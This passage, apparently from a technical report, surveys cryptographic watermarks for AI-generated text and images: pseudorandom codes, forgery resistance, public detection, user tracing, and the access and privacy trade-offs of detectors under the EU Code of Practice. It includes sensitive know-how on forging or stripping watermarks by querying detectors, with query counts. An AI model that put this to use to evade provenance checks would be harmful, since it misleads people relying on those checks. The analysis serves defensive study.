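Halving the entropy per word quadruples the length of text needed to detect the watermark. Christ and colleagues prove that no undetectable scheme can mark highly predictable answers, because such answers come up so often that an observer would notice any change in their frequency.

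The scheme's detector needs a long stretch of unchanged text, so scattered edits can defeat it. Gloaguen and colleagues reported in 2024 that the scheme had not been tested experimentally and might be hard to use because it generates text slowly.

### Pseudorandom codes

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage, for instance by repeating every bit three times. The repetition makes the message robust but creates an obvious pattern, which an undetectable watermark can't have. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) combines robustness with undetectability. In a pseudorandom code, each codeword looks like random bits to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can recognise it even when many of its bits are wrong.

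The software watermarks text by generating a fresh codeword and using its bits in place of random numbers. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 30% chance of being 1. If the codeword bit is 1, the software raises that chance to 60%, and if the codeword bit is 0, it lowers the chance to zero. Since codeword bits look like fair coin tosses, the average is still 30%. When the model gives 0 and 1 equal chances, the software copies the codeword bit. The finished text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and the detector can decode it without first finding an intact seed.

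The detector's secret is a list of parity checks. Each check names a few positions in the codeword at which the number of 1s should be even. Unrelated text passes about half of the checks by chance. If a share e of the bits is wrong, a check on t positions passes with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2e)^t

Suppose there are 10,000 checks, each covering five positions. Unmarked text passes about 5,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 50. Marked text passes about 6,640 if 10% of its bits are wrong, and about 5,160 if 25% are wrong, which is still three standard deviations above chance. The wrong bits include those where the model's probabilities overrode the codeword and those changed by later edits.

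Checks that cover fewer positions tolerate more errors, so the watermark survives more editing. But if each check covers too few positions, an outsider can find the checks by exhaustive search, and the key is no longer secret. Christ and Gunn therefore let the number of positions per check grow slowly with the length of the codeword.

Christ and Gunn's proof relies on the assumption that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. Roughly, this means that nobody can efficiently solve a large system of odd-or-even equations when some of the stated answers are wrong. The proof requires either an unusually strong form of this assumption or the ordinary form plus a less standard assumption called planted XOR. A conference reviewer pointed out that a published result had disproved the version of planted XOR in their first draft, and they avoided the problem by changing the parameters.

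Under these assumptions, the watermark survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below 50% of the bits. If the text is also varied enough, it survives random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%. The watermark would be less robust in practice, because surviving higher error rates requires longer texts and paraphrasing doesn't introduce errors at random.

### Stronger codes and stronger adversaries

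Several later results deal with deliberate edits. Golowich and Moitra (2024) constructed an undetectable watermark that survives a fixed share of insertions, substitutions and deletions, even if an adversary chooses them. Their code uses a large alphabet instead of bits, so the text must have considerably more entropy. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) avoids the large alphabet but relies on a less standard conjecture. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) develops codes that have a fixed-size alphabet and can carry more data for their length. "Public-key" here means that anyone can create a codeword but recognising one takes a secret key, which is the reverse of public detection.

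The early proofs also assumed that the editor had learned nothing from other marked answers. Real users send many prompts, and some could see the detector's results. Lin and colleagues credit *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) with the first codes that remain robust when an adversary can request codewords and test altered ones. For images, *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) considers adversaries who can query the detector in batches.

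Confidence in all these schemes depends on their underlying assumptions. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) still cites the strong form of LPN as the basis for pseudorandom codes, while *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) bases undetectability on the difficulty of a different learning problem. Researchers are also trying to break the codes. For example, *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) examines codes built from short parity checks like those described above.

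Practical progress has been easiest with images, which contain far more entropy than text. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* uses a pseudorandom code to choose the starting noise of a diffusion model. In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the watermark was robust and preserved image quality. Predictable text remains difficult to watermark. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) addresses this problem with a scheme whose soundness and undetectability come from a pseudorandom code. None of the text watermarks that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral have described uses these constructions, so the proofs don't apply to the marks on Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT text.

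Robustness also has a theoretical limit. According to Christ and colleagues, *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) shows that an adversary can remove any watermark, under strong assumptions about the adversary's ability to rephrase text.

### Why a robust mark cannot vouch for exact wording

A robust detector must accept the altered inquiry summary from earlier, because it differs from a real answer by only one word. But the model never produced that exact text, so accepting it violates unforgeability. Therefore, no single detector can satisfy both definitions.

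Christ and Gunn's solution puts one watermark in the text and runs two tests on it. The detection test uses a secret key and tolerates edits, while the attribution test uses a public key and deliberately tolerates none. For attribution, the software signs the part of the answer it has already written and hides the signature in the words that follow. The attribution test extracts the signature, checks it, and returns the portion of the text that matches the model's output word for word.

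The detection test would find a watermark in the altered summary, but the attribution test would not return the sentence that accuses the director. A newspaper with both results could report that the model was involved without attributing the accusation to it. The results wouldn't show who changed the sentence.

A common type of signature has 512 bits, so text with half a bit of entropy per token needs at least 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, to hold one. Error correction increases that length. Short messages would therefore allow the detection test but not the attribution test.

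#### Recovering the original text

Lin and colleagues instead relax the definition of forgery. A forger wins only with a text that is far from everything the model wrote for them. Robustness and unforgeability then combine into a single condition, which must hold except with negligible probability:

Det(x) = yes if and only if x is close to some answer in Q

This would still let the altered summary pass. Lin and colleagues therefore add recoverability, meaning the detector also returns the original text. A reader would see that the model had originally written that the director "did not take the money".

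*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) argued that existing unforgeable watermarks are weak because ordinary digital signatures are fragile, and conjectured that a more tolerant signature was possible. Two months later, Lin and colleagues built one. Their software divides the answer into blocks of fixed length and computes a digest of each, which can be used to check whether another text differs from that block in few places or many. It signs the digest and hides both in the next block. The detector extracts the digest and signature and uses them to check whether the previous block is close enough to the one the software signed.

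The secret-key version tolerates substitutions in a fixed share of each block, while the share that the public-key version tolerates shrinks as the blocks get longer. Neither version is guaranteed to survive insertions, because one extra word shifts all the later text out of line with the blocks. The protection against forgery also excludes the final block, since no later block carries its signature. The construction needs a suitable hidden code, standard signatures and collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can find two inputs with the same digest.

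Recoverability could leak information that the other schemes don't. Lin and colleagues suggest that an instructor could use it to see which AI text a student had copied, but it could also expose words that a writer had deliberately removed. Suppose a lawyer has a model draft a letter and then replaces the client's name with a pseudonym of the same length. Because the edited letter is close to the original, the detector may return the draft with the real name. If the key is public, anyone who received the letter could try this.

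### Marks that anyone can check

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for letting the public test for a watermark. Someone who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical record may not want to send the summary to the provider. In a court case about harmful text, the accused provider shouldn't be the only party able to say whether its model wrote the text.

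The software first generates a block of ℓ tokens normally. It signs a digest of this block, adds error correction and scrambles the result so that it looks random. It then hides one bit of the result in each of the next blocks. To hide a bit, it generates ℓ tokens, computes a one-bit digest of them, and tries again until the digest matches the bit. Each block takes two attempts on average. Anyone with the public key can recover the signature and check it against the first block.

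The cost in length is substantial. If the hidden data has b bits, the text needs

ℓ + bℓ = ℓ(b + 1) tokens

Embedding a 512-bit signature in blocks of 16 tokens takes 8,208 tokens, or about 6,200 words, before error correction. Smaller blocks shorten the text but leave the model fewer possible wordings per block, so repeated attempts to find one that fits the signature are more likely to distort its choices. Error correction lets the scheme skip a limited number of blocks where the model has almost no choice. Fairoze and colleagues implemented the scheme and report that it met their formal claims.

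The watermark survives only if a long enough run of tokens stays unchanged. A forger would have to copy such a run from a real answer, but could still add their own text around it. Publishing the key also makes the watermark detectable to everyone who has the key, so they can all tell that a text came from the model.

### Tracing text among many users

Cohen and colleagues encode each user's number with a small set of keys, so the detector doesn't have to search through a separate key for every user. For a number of L bits, the provider creates 2L keys, one for each possible value of each bit. A billion users need 30 bits, or 60 keys. If the third bit of Alice's number is 1, her text contains blocks marked with the key for "third bit is 1" and none marked with the key for "third bit is 0". The detector tries all 60 keys and works out the number from the ones that match.

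This makes the search much faster but requires a lot of text. Each block has to be long enough to carry a detectable zero-bit watermark, and the software assigns blocks to bits at random. To include every bit at least once, except with probability e^(−s), it needs about

L(ln L + s) blocks

For 30 bits and a failure rate of about 1 in 1,100 (s = 7), this is 312 blocks. At 100 tokens per block, the text would be 31,200 tokens long, or about 23,000 words. PURA, described earlier, fits 30 bits into 200 tokens, but the evidence for it is experimental, while Cohen and colleagues prove their guarantee against every efficient adversary. Their scheme can also identify a text as AI-generated from a single intact block, so detection needs less text than tracing.

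Several users might combine their answers to avoid being traced. Cohen and colleagues handle this with fingerprinting codes, which film distributors can use to trace leaked copies. If up to c users collude, the code identifies at least one of them and, except with negligible probability, no one outside the group. The number of blocks grows in proportion to c² log² c, so preparing for four colluders instead of two takes 16 times as much text.

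The protection for innocent users is limited to the attack modeled in the game, where colluders combine answers they requested from their own accounts. The protection doesn't cover the colleague who altered Alice's memo, because the marked text came from Alice's account. The scheme would trace the altered memo to her without contradicting the proof.

### Why users cannot see a hidden payload

Cohen and colleagues' watermark is both undetectable and able to identify users. This combination is possible because undetectability hides the payload as well as the key. If nobody can distinguish text carrying Alice's number from unmarked text, and nobody can distinguish a zero-bit watermark from unmarked text, then nobody can distinguish the two watermarks from each other. Let Wat(Alice) be the version with her number and Wat(0) the zero-bit version. For any adversary without the keys,

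|Pr[A(Wat(Alice)) = 1] − Pr[A(Wat(0)) = 1]| ≤ 2 negl(λ)

Because doubling a negligible probability leaves it negligible, the guarantee that stops a rival from learning the key also stops Alice from finding out whether her text identifies her.

Users can learn slightly more about weaker watermarks. They might discover that two customers' accounts use separate keys by comparing the statistical patterns in their answers, much as Desyatirikov compared Claude models. But matching patterns wouldn't rule out a payload, since the provider could hide one by another method. A public detection key wouldn't rule one out either, because the same text could carry a second watermark under a secret key.

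#### Possible ways to settle the question

The following ideas, unlike the schemes above, are proposals based on general cryptographic tools. There seems to be no published case of a provider using them to show that its text watermark carries no user number.

The simplest option is the independent audit described earlier, though users would have to trust the auditor. A cryptographic commitment could make changes between audits easier to notice. The provider would publish c = H(k, s), a hash of its key k and a random number s. The hash would not reveal the key, and the provider could not later find a different key that matched it. An auditor who saw k and s could confirm that the provider still had the key it had committed to. But the commitment alone wouldn't show that the software used this key, or that it used no others.

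A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it, could fill that gap. With each answer, the provider would prove that the committed model and key had produced it from the user's prompt without using the account number. Proving this for every answer from a large model would take a great deal of computation.

The proof would also have to cover any random numbers that don't come from the key. In the scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, the opening of each answer comes from ordinary random draws. A dishonest provider could choose an opening that encoded the account number, and the result would look just as random. To counter this, the user could supply part of the randomness. Aaronson's basic method allows less of this kind of cheating because it uses no further randomness once the key is fixed, but its watermark isn't undetectable. A provider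 could also put the account number in hidden instructions to the model, so the proof would have to cover those as well.

### The schemes compared

The table lists what researchers have proved under their stated assumptions. "No guarantee" means the proof does not cover the property, not that someone has broken it.

| Scheme | Undetectable without the keys | Survives edits | Resists forgery | Anyone can check | Identifies users | Main cost |
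|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | Yes | Only if a long stretch stays intact | No guarantee | No | No | Long text and slow generation |
| Christ and Gunn, detection test | Yes | Yes, for random substitutions and, in varied text, deletions | No guarantee | No | Not in the zero-bit form | Text with enough entropy |
| Christ and Gunn, attribution test | Yes | No, by design | Yes | Yes | No | Room for a signature |
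| Golowich and Moitra | Yes | Yes, for a fixed share of deliberate edits | No guarantee | No | No | More entropy |
| Fairoze and colleagues | Yes | Only if a long stretch stays intact | Yes, unless the forger copies a long stretch | Yes | No | A block of tokens for every hidden bit |
| Cohen and colleagues | Yes | Depends on the zero-bit scheme inside it | Only against colluders using their own answers | No | Yes | Hundreds of blocks to trace a user |
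| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for substitutions | Yes, for text far from any real answer | In the public-key version | No | A signature in every block, and possible exposure of deleted words |

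## Who may run the detector, and what checking reveals

None of the large providers uses a publicly detectable watermark for text, so a reader who wants to check a passage depends on the company whose model may have written it. That company decides who can use its detector. Wider access lets more people verify a mark, but the detector's answers can help outsiders learn the watermark's rule, and the texts people submit show the company what they are reading.

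### Four ways to offer a detector

A provider can keep its detector private, open it to approved organisations, offer it to everyone as an online service, or publish what people need to run it on their own computers.

| Arrangement | Who can check | Whom people must trust | What outsiders can learn about the key | What the provider learns about the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret detector | Only the provider | The provider | Nothing from the detector | Any text that someone asks it to test |
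| Restricted detector | Approved organisations | The provider and the organisation | Little, unless someone misuses an approved account | The organisation, the text and the time |
| Open query service | Anyone | The provider | More with every answer | The text, the time and the sender's internet address |
| Published detection key | Anyone | The maker of the software | Possibly the whole key, depending on the design | Nothing, if the software runs offline |

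Restricted access allows some independent testing. A newspaper with an account can submit texts whose origin it knows and count how often the detector is wrong. Its readers still have to trust both the newspaper and the provider.

If a provider published its key, people could check text themselves instead of trusting the provider's answer, but with the text watermarks now in use, anyone could also forge the mark. Publishing only the method is much safer. Mistral has explained how its text detector, TextOrca, works, and OpenAI plans to release textGrain's code, but nobody can use either to test a real text without the company's key. C2PA signatures don't have this problem, because software checks them with a public certificate that can't be used to sign.

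### What the Code requires

Measure 2.1 of the European Code of Practice requires signatories to offer a detector for every marking technique they use. They can publish a specification, supply software or run an online service. Access must be free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, universities and civil society groups always get unlimited free access.

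Freshfields summarises the Code as requiring detection tools that are hosted in the EU or can run locally. The text published by Bontcheva and colleagues is less strict about location. It requires an online service to be "accessible to users in the Union" and to follow EU rules on sending personal data abroad. Under that wording, a detector on an American server could comply if the data transfer was lawful.

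The public must generally be able to check any provider's content it may encounter. But signatories can limit detectors for text watermarks to verified experts with a legitimate need, including the groups that get unlimited free access, because the results may be misleading. Signatories must lift this restriction once more reliable detectors have become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date.

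The Code also protects people who submit content. Signatories must treat the content as sensitive, use it only to check for marks and delete it immediately after the test, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as voluntary feedback. They may keep minimal traffic logs for a limited time to prevent abuse. Anyone who runs a check can request a digitally signed result containing a digest of the content, the time and the name of the detector. The signed result proves what the detector reported, but not that the report was correct.

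A signatory that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one recognises content marked earlier. This requirement helps readers, but it could make it harder for a provider to retire a leaked key. If a company closes and nobody takes over its detector, it must give the detector to the market surveillance authorities. For a text watermark, that would probably mean giving the state the secret key.

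### Who has access in December 2026

Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, and the company accepts applications from the kinds of organisation named in the Code, including law enforcement, and from selected enterprises that need to check their own Claude output. It says it plans to widen access over time. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that most people still couldn't test a text for Claude's watermark in late November. For files, Anthropic offers a free public tool that reads its Content Credentials.

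OpenAI also treats text differently from other content. Rijo reports that researchers and expert organisations can apply to use its text detector, and that the company decides on each application separately. Its public website has checked images since May 2026 and audio since the end of July, when developers also gained access through an API. If the website finds no signal, OpenAI draws no conclusion about the content's origin, because it acknowledges that people can remove the signals.

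The main change since October is Mistral's detection API and public verification page, announced on 2 December 2026 in *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. Mistral watermarks both text and images, so if the page checks both, ordinary readers can now test a text for one large provider's watermark. Mistral says it does not retain the files it analyses, according to *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* (Williams, 2026).

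Mistral's chat app, Vibe, marks output by default, including output from other companies' models that it hosts. A positive result from Mistral's detector may therefore identify the app but not the model's maker. Customers of Mistral's API and its Studio platform get marks only if they switch them on, so a negative result does little to rule out other products built on Mistral's models as the source of a text.

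### What the answers reveal about the key

An outsider who wants to learn a watermark's rule can collect marked text, as in the stealing studies described earlier. A detector offers a shortcut, because if its score rises when someone changes a word, the watermark probably favours the new word in that position.

Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, measured how much access to a detector helps an adversary. They tested three watermarks on two open models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, and gave the adversary a detector that returned a confidence score. The adversary tried to make another model's text pass as watermarked, and to get text from the watermarked model that the detector would miss. For the second task, the adversary could also see the five most likely tokens at each step through the provider's API. The table gives the results for Llama 2.

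| Watermark | Forgeries accepted | Queries per token to forge | Marks evaded | Queries per token to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 98% | 3.0 | 100% | 2.4 |
| One green list for the whole text | 98% | 3.0 | 96% | 2.7 |
| Distortion-free method | 85% | 2.9 | 96% | 1.6 |

At these rates, forging a 200-token passage takes about 590 queries to the green-list detector. The 2024 stealing method used millions of tokens of watermarked text before it could forge anything. But an attacker who has stolen the rule can keep forging without the detector, while one who relies on the detector must query it again for each new forgery.

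Pang and colleagues expect similar attacks to work on image watermarks, though they did not test any. This matters for the public image checkers because outsiders can already query them.

A detector that returns only yes or no reveals less about the watermark than one that returns a score, because most small changes to a text don't change the answer. OpenAI's text detector returns only yes or no. The Code permits more detailed results, such as the share of a text that a model wrote or the places where it made changes. These details would help readers interpret the result, but would also help outsiders work out which words the watermark favours. The Code encourages providers to reserve detailed results for some users, but its stated reason is to avoid confusing the public, and it does not mention protecting the key here.

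#### Adding noise to the score

Pang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the score before anyone sees it. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any single record. The noise has to hide the effect of changing one word. In a green-list text of T tokens, with a share γ of the vocabulary on the list and a window of h preceding tokens, one substitution can move the score by at most

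Δ = (h + 1) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

For 200 tokens, half the vocabulary on the list and a window of one token, Δ is 2 / 7.07, or about 0.28.

If the service drew new noise for every query, an outsider could send the same text many times and average the noise away. The service therefore computes the noise from the text and a second secret it holds, so the same text always gets the same score and the service doesn't have to store earlier queries.

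In the green-list test on Llama 2, the noise reduced the share of successful forgeries from 98% to zero and the detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 97.2%. But the adversary in this test did not adapt to the noise, and Pang and colleagues point out that a forger could do so by sending many more queries. They also found the defence less effective against people who use the detector to remove a mark.

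The loss of accuracy could be much greater for a weaker watermark. In the earlier green-list example, 65% of the tokens in a marked passage of 200 tokens were green, and the average score was 4.24. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector finds about 98% of such passages. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4Δ, or 1.13, the provider must raise the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.5 to keep false positives at 1%, and the detector then finds only about 69% of the marked passages. Longer texts would reduce the loss. OpenAI's watermark is already hard to detect in short passages, so adding noise could greatly reduce its detector's accuracy.

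No one seems to have published a test of this defence on a commercial detector. Later theoretical work has instead focused on the codes and image watermarks mentioned earlier, which provably survive editing by someone who can query the detector.

### What a check reveals about the person checking

WITNESS's report on Content Credentials, quoted in Techdirt, warns that verification can create a record. Depending on the software, a reader's device may have to contact an outside server to validate a file, and the server can log "who verified what, from where, and when". According to WITNESS, C2PA's specifications contain no consent mechanism or opt-out for this. Creators face a similar problem, because signing a file may involve contacting a server for a time stamp. That can link a photographer's device and location to a picture before she has published it.

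Software could avoid some of these records by staying offline, but it would then miss recent warnings, such as Nikon's revocation of its camera certificates. If the software looks up a single certificate on a server, the reader gives up some privacy for protection against forgery. The software could instead periodically download the full list of revoked certificates. This would not reveal to the server which file the reader was checking, but the list could be out of date.

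Checking a text watermark online exposes more, because the detector usually needs the text. Suppose a civil servant leaks a ministry's confidential report to a journalist, who wants to know whether a chatbot wrote it. On Tuesday afternoon, she submits it to a provider's detector through her newspaper's account. The provider now has the report, the name of the newspaper and the time. If the provider kept that record and the ministry obtained it, the ministry would know when the newspaper already had the report and could rule out every employee who first opened the file after that.

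If the provider's model did write the report, the journalist has also given the provider the exact text it needs to search its stored conversations for the account that produced the report. If the document were instead a leaked memo from the provider, her query could alert the company to the leak.

The Code forbids signatories from using submitted text in these ways. But outsiders can't easily confirm that a company has deleted a query. A court might also order a company to preserve data it would normally erase, as happened to OpenAI in the *New York Times* case.

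The Code requires watermark detectors to work together by February 2027, which could spread the report further. If nobody knows which company's model wrote the report, a common interface might send it to ten companies, and the journalist would have to trust all of them. A public marker in the text that identifies the right detector would keep the report away from the other nine.

### Remedies and their costs

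Deleting submitted texts immediately is the simplest way to protect the people who submit them, but it also removes evidence of abuse. Someone probing the watermark may send hundreds of nearly identical passages, and a provider that keeps no text can't compare them later. The traffic logs that the Code allows would still show an unusual number of requests, but they could also show that a newspaper had checked something on a particular day.

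Rate limits slow probing. At 50 checks a day, one account would take 12 days to make the 590 queries needed to forge a 200-token passage. Twelve accounts could finish in a day, so Pang and colleagues also recommend verifying users' identities. Identity checks protect the key, but they require the journalist to give her name, which she may have good reason to avoid. The Code encourages rate limits as a defence against attacks, but it also guarantees unlimited requests to a long list of organisations, and an attacker could steal an account from any of them.

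Pang and colleagues recommend limiting queries to the model as well as to the detector. They found that choosing at random among more than seven keys almost eliminated successful forgeries by the 2024 stealing method. But using that many keys also let an adversary who queried the model repeatedly produce unmarked text more than 97% of the time.

Local detection keeps the text on the reader's computer. It works well for signed metadata, but if the program contained a provider's secret watermark key, anyone able to take the program apart would eventually get the key. Publicly detectable watermarks avoid this problem but need much longer texts. A provider also can't limit how many tests people run on their own machines.

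The Code encourages another option, in which the reader uploads only data derived from the content that doesn't reveal its meaning. For a watermark with a window of four tokens, the data could be a digest of each run of five tokens, if the provider had designed the watermark to work with digests. A stranger couldn't read the report directly from the digests, but a ministry that had the original could compute the same digests and recognise it, as could a provider with the text in its logs.

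Private computation, a cryptographic method, offers stronger protection because it lets a server process data it cannot read. The journalist's computer would encrypt the report, the provider would run its detector on the encrypted text, and only the journalist could read the result. This takes far more computation than an ordinary check. The provider could count her queries but could not inspect them for signs of probing. The system would also have to reveal only the final result, since a separate score for each word would expose the watermark's rule. No large provider is known to offer this for text.

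### The dispute over access

The case for open detectors is strongest when someone faces an accusation. Universities and some other organisations can get access to Anthropic's detector, but individual students can't. A university could therefore accuse a student based on a test that the student can't repeat or try on other essays. With access, the student could check whether the detector also flags work from before the watermark existed, and whether removing a quotation or a translated paragraph changes the result.

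Providers have reasons to be cautious about who may run the detector. A student who used Claude could check an essay repeatedly and edit it until the mark disappeared, and a forger could use the detector's results to make a false mark more convincing. OpenAI also says that views on the responsible uses of text detection are still developing.

Open detectors would also give statistical results to people who may misread them. Suppose 10 of 100 students hand in 400-token passages written by ChatGPT, and the detector has a false-positive rate of 1%. At the 92% detection rate OpenAI reported for unedited text, the detector would flag about nine of the ten, along with about one honest student, so a flag would be right 91% of the time. If the ten students had replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms, the detector would catch only 17% of their passages. It would still flag about one honest student,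 so a flag would be right only 65% of the time. Editing therefore makes both positive and negative results less reliable.

Linking detectors together could increase the number of false accusations. If a teacher tests an essay against ten companies' watermarks, each with an independent false-positive rate of 1%, an essay written without AI has nearly a 10% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The companies would need stricter thresholds to prevent this, and would then miss more watermarked text.

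Even a correct match can lead to an unfair accusation, as with the press releases that Axios described. Restricting access to the detector doesn't prevent this, because an approved university can also accuse someone unfairly.

Letting an independent body use the detector could meet some of the objections on both sides. The Code already entitles researchers and civil society groups to use text detectors, so one of them could test an accused student's essay without the provider having to open the service to everyone. Repeating the test would show only whether the university had reported the result honestly. To judge whether the result was right, the independent body would also have to test comparable essays written without AI, and the student would have to share her drafts.
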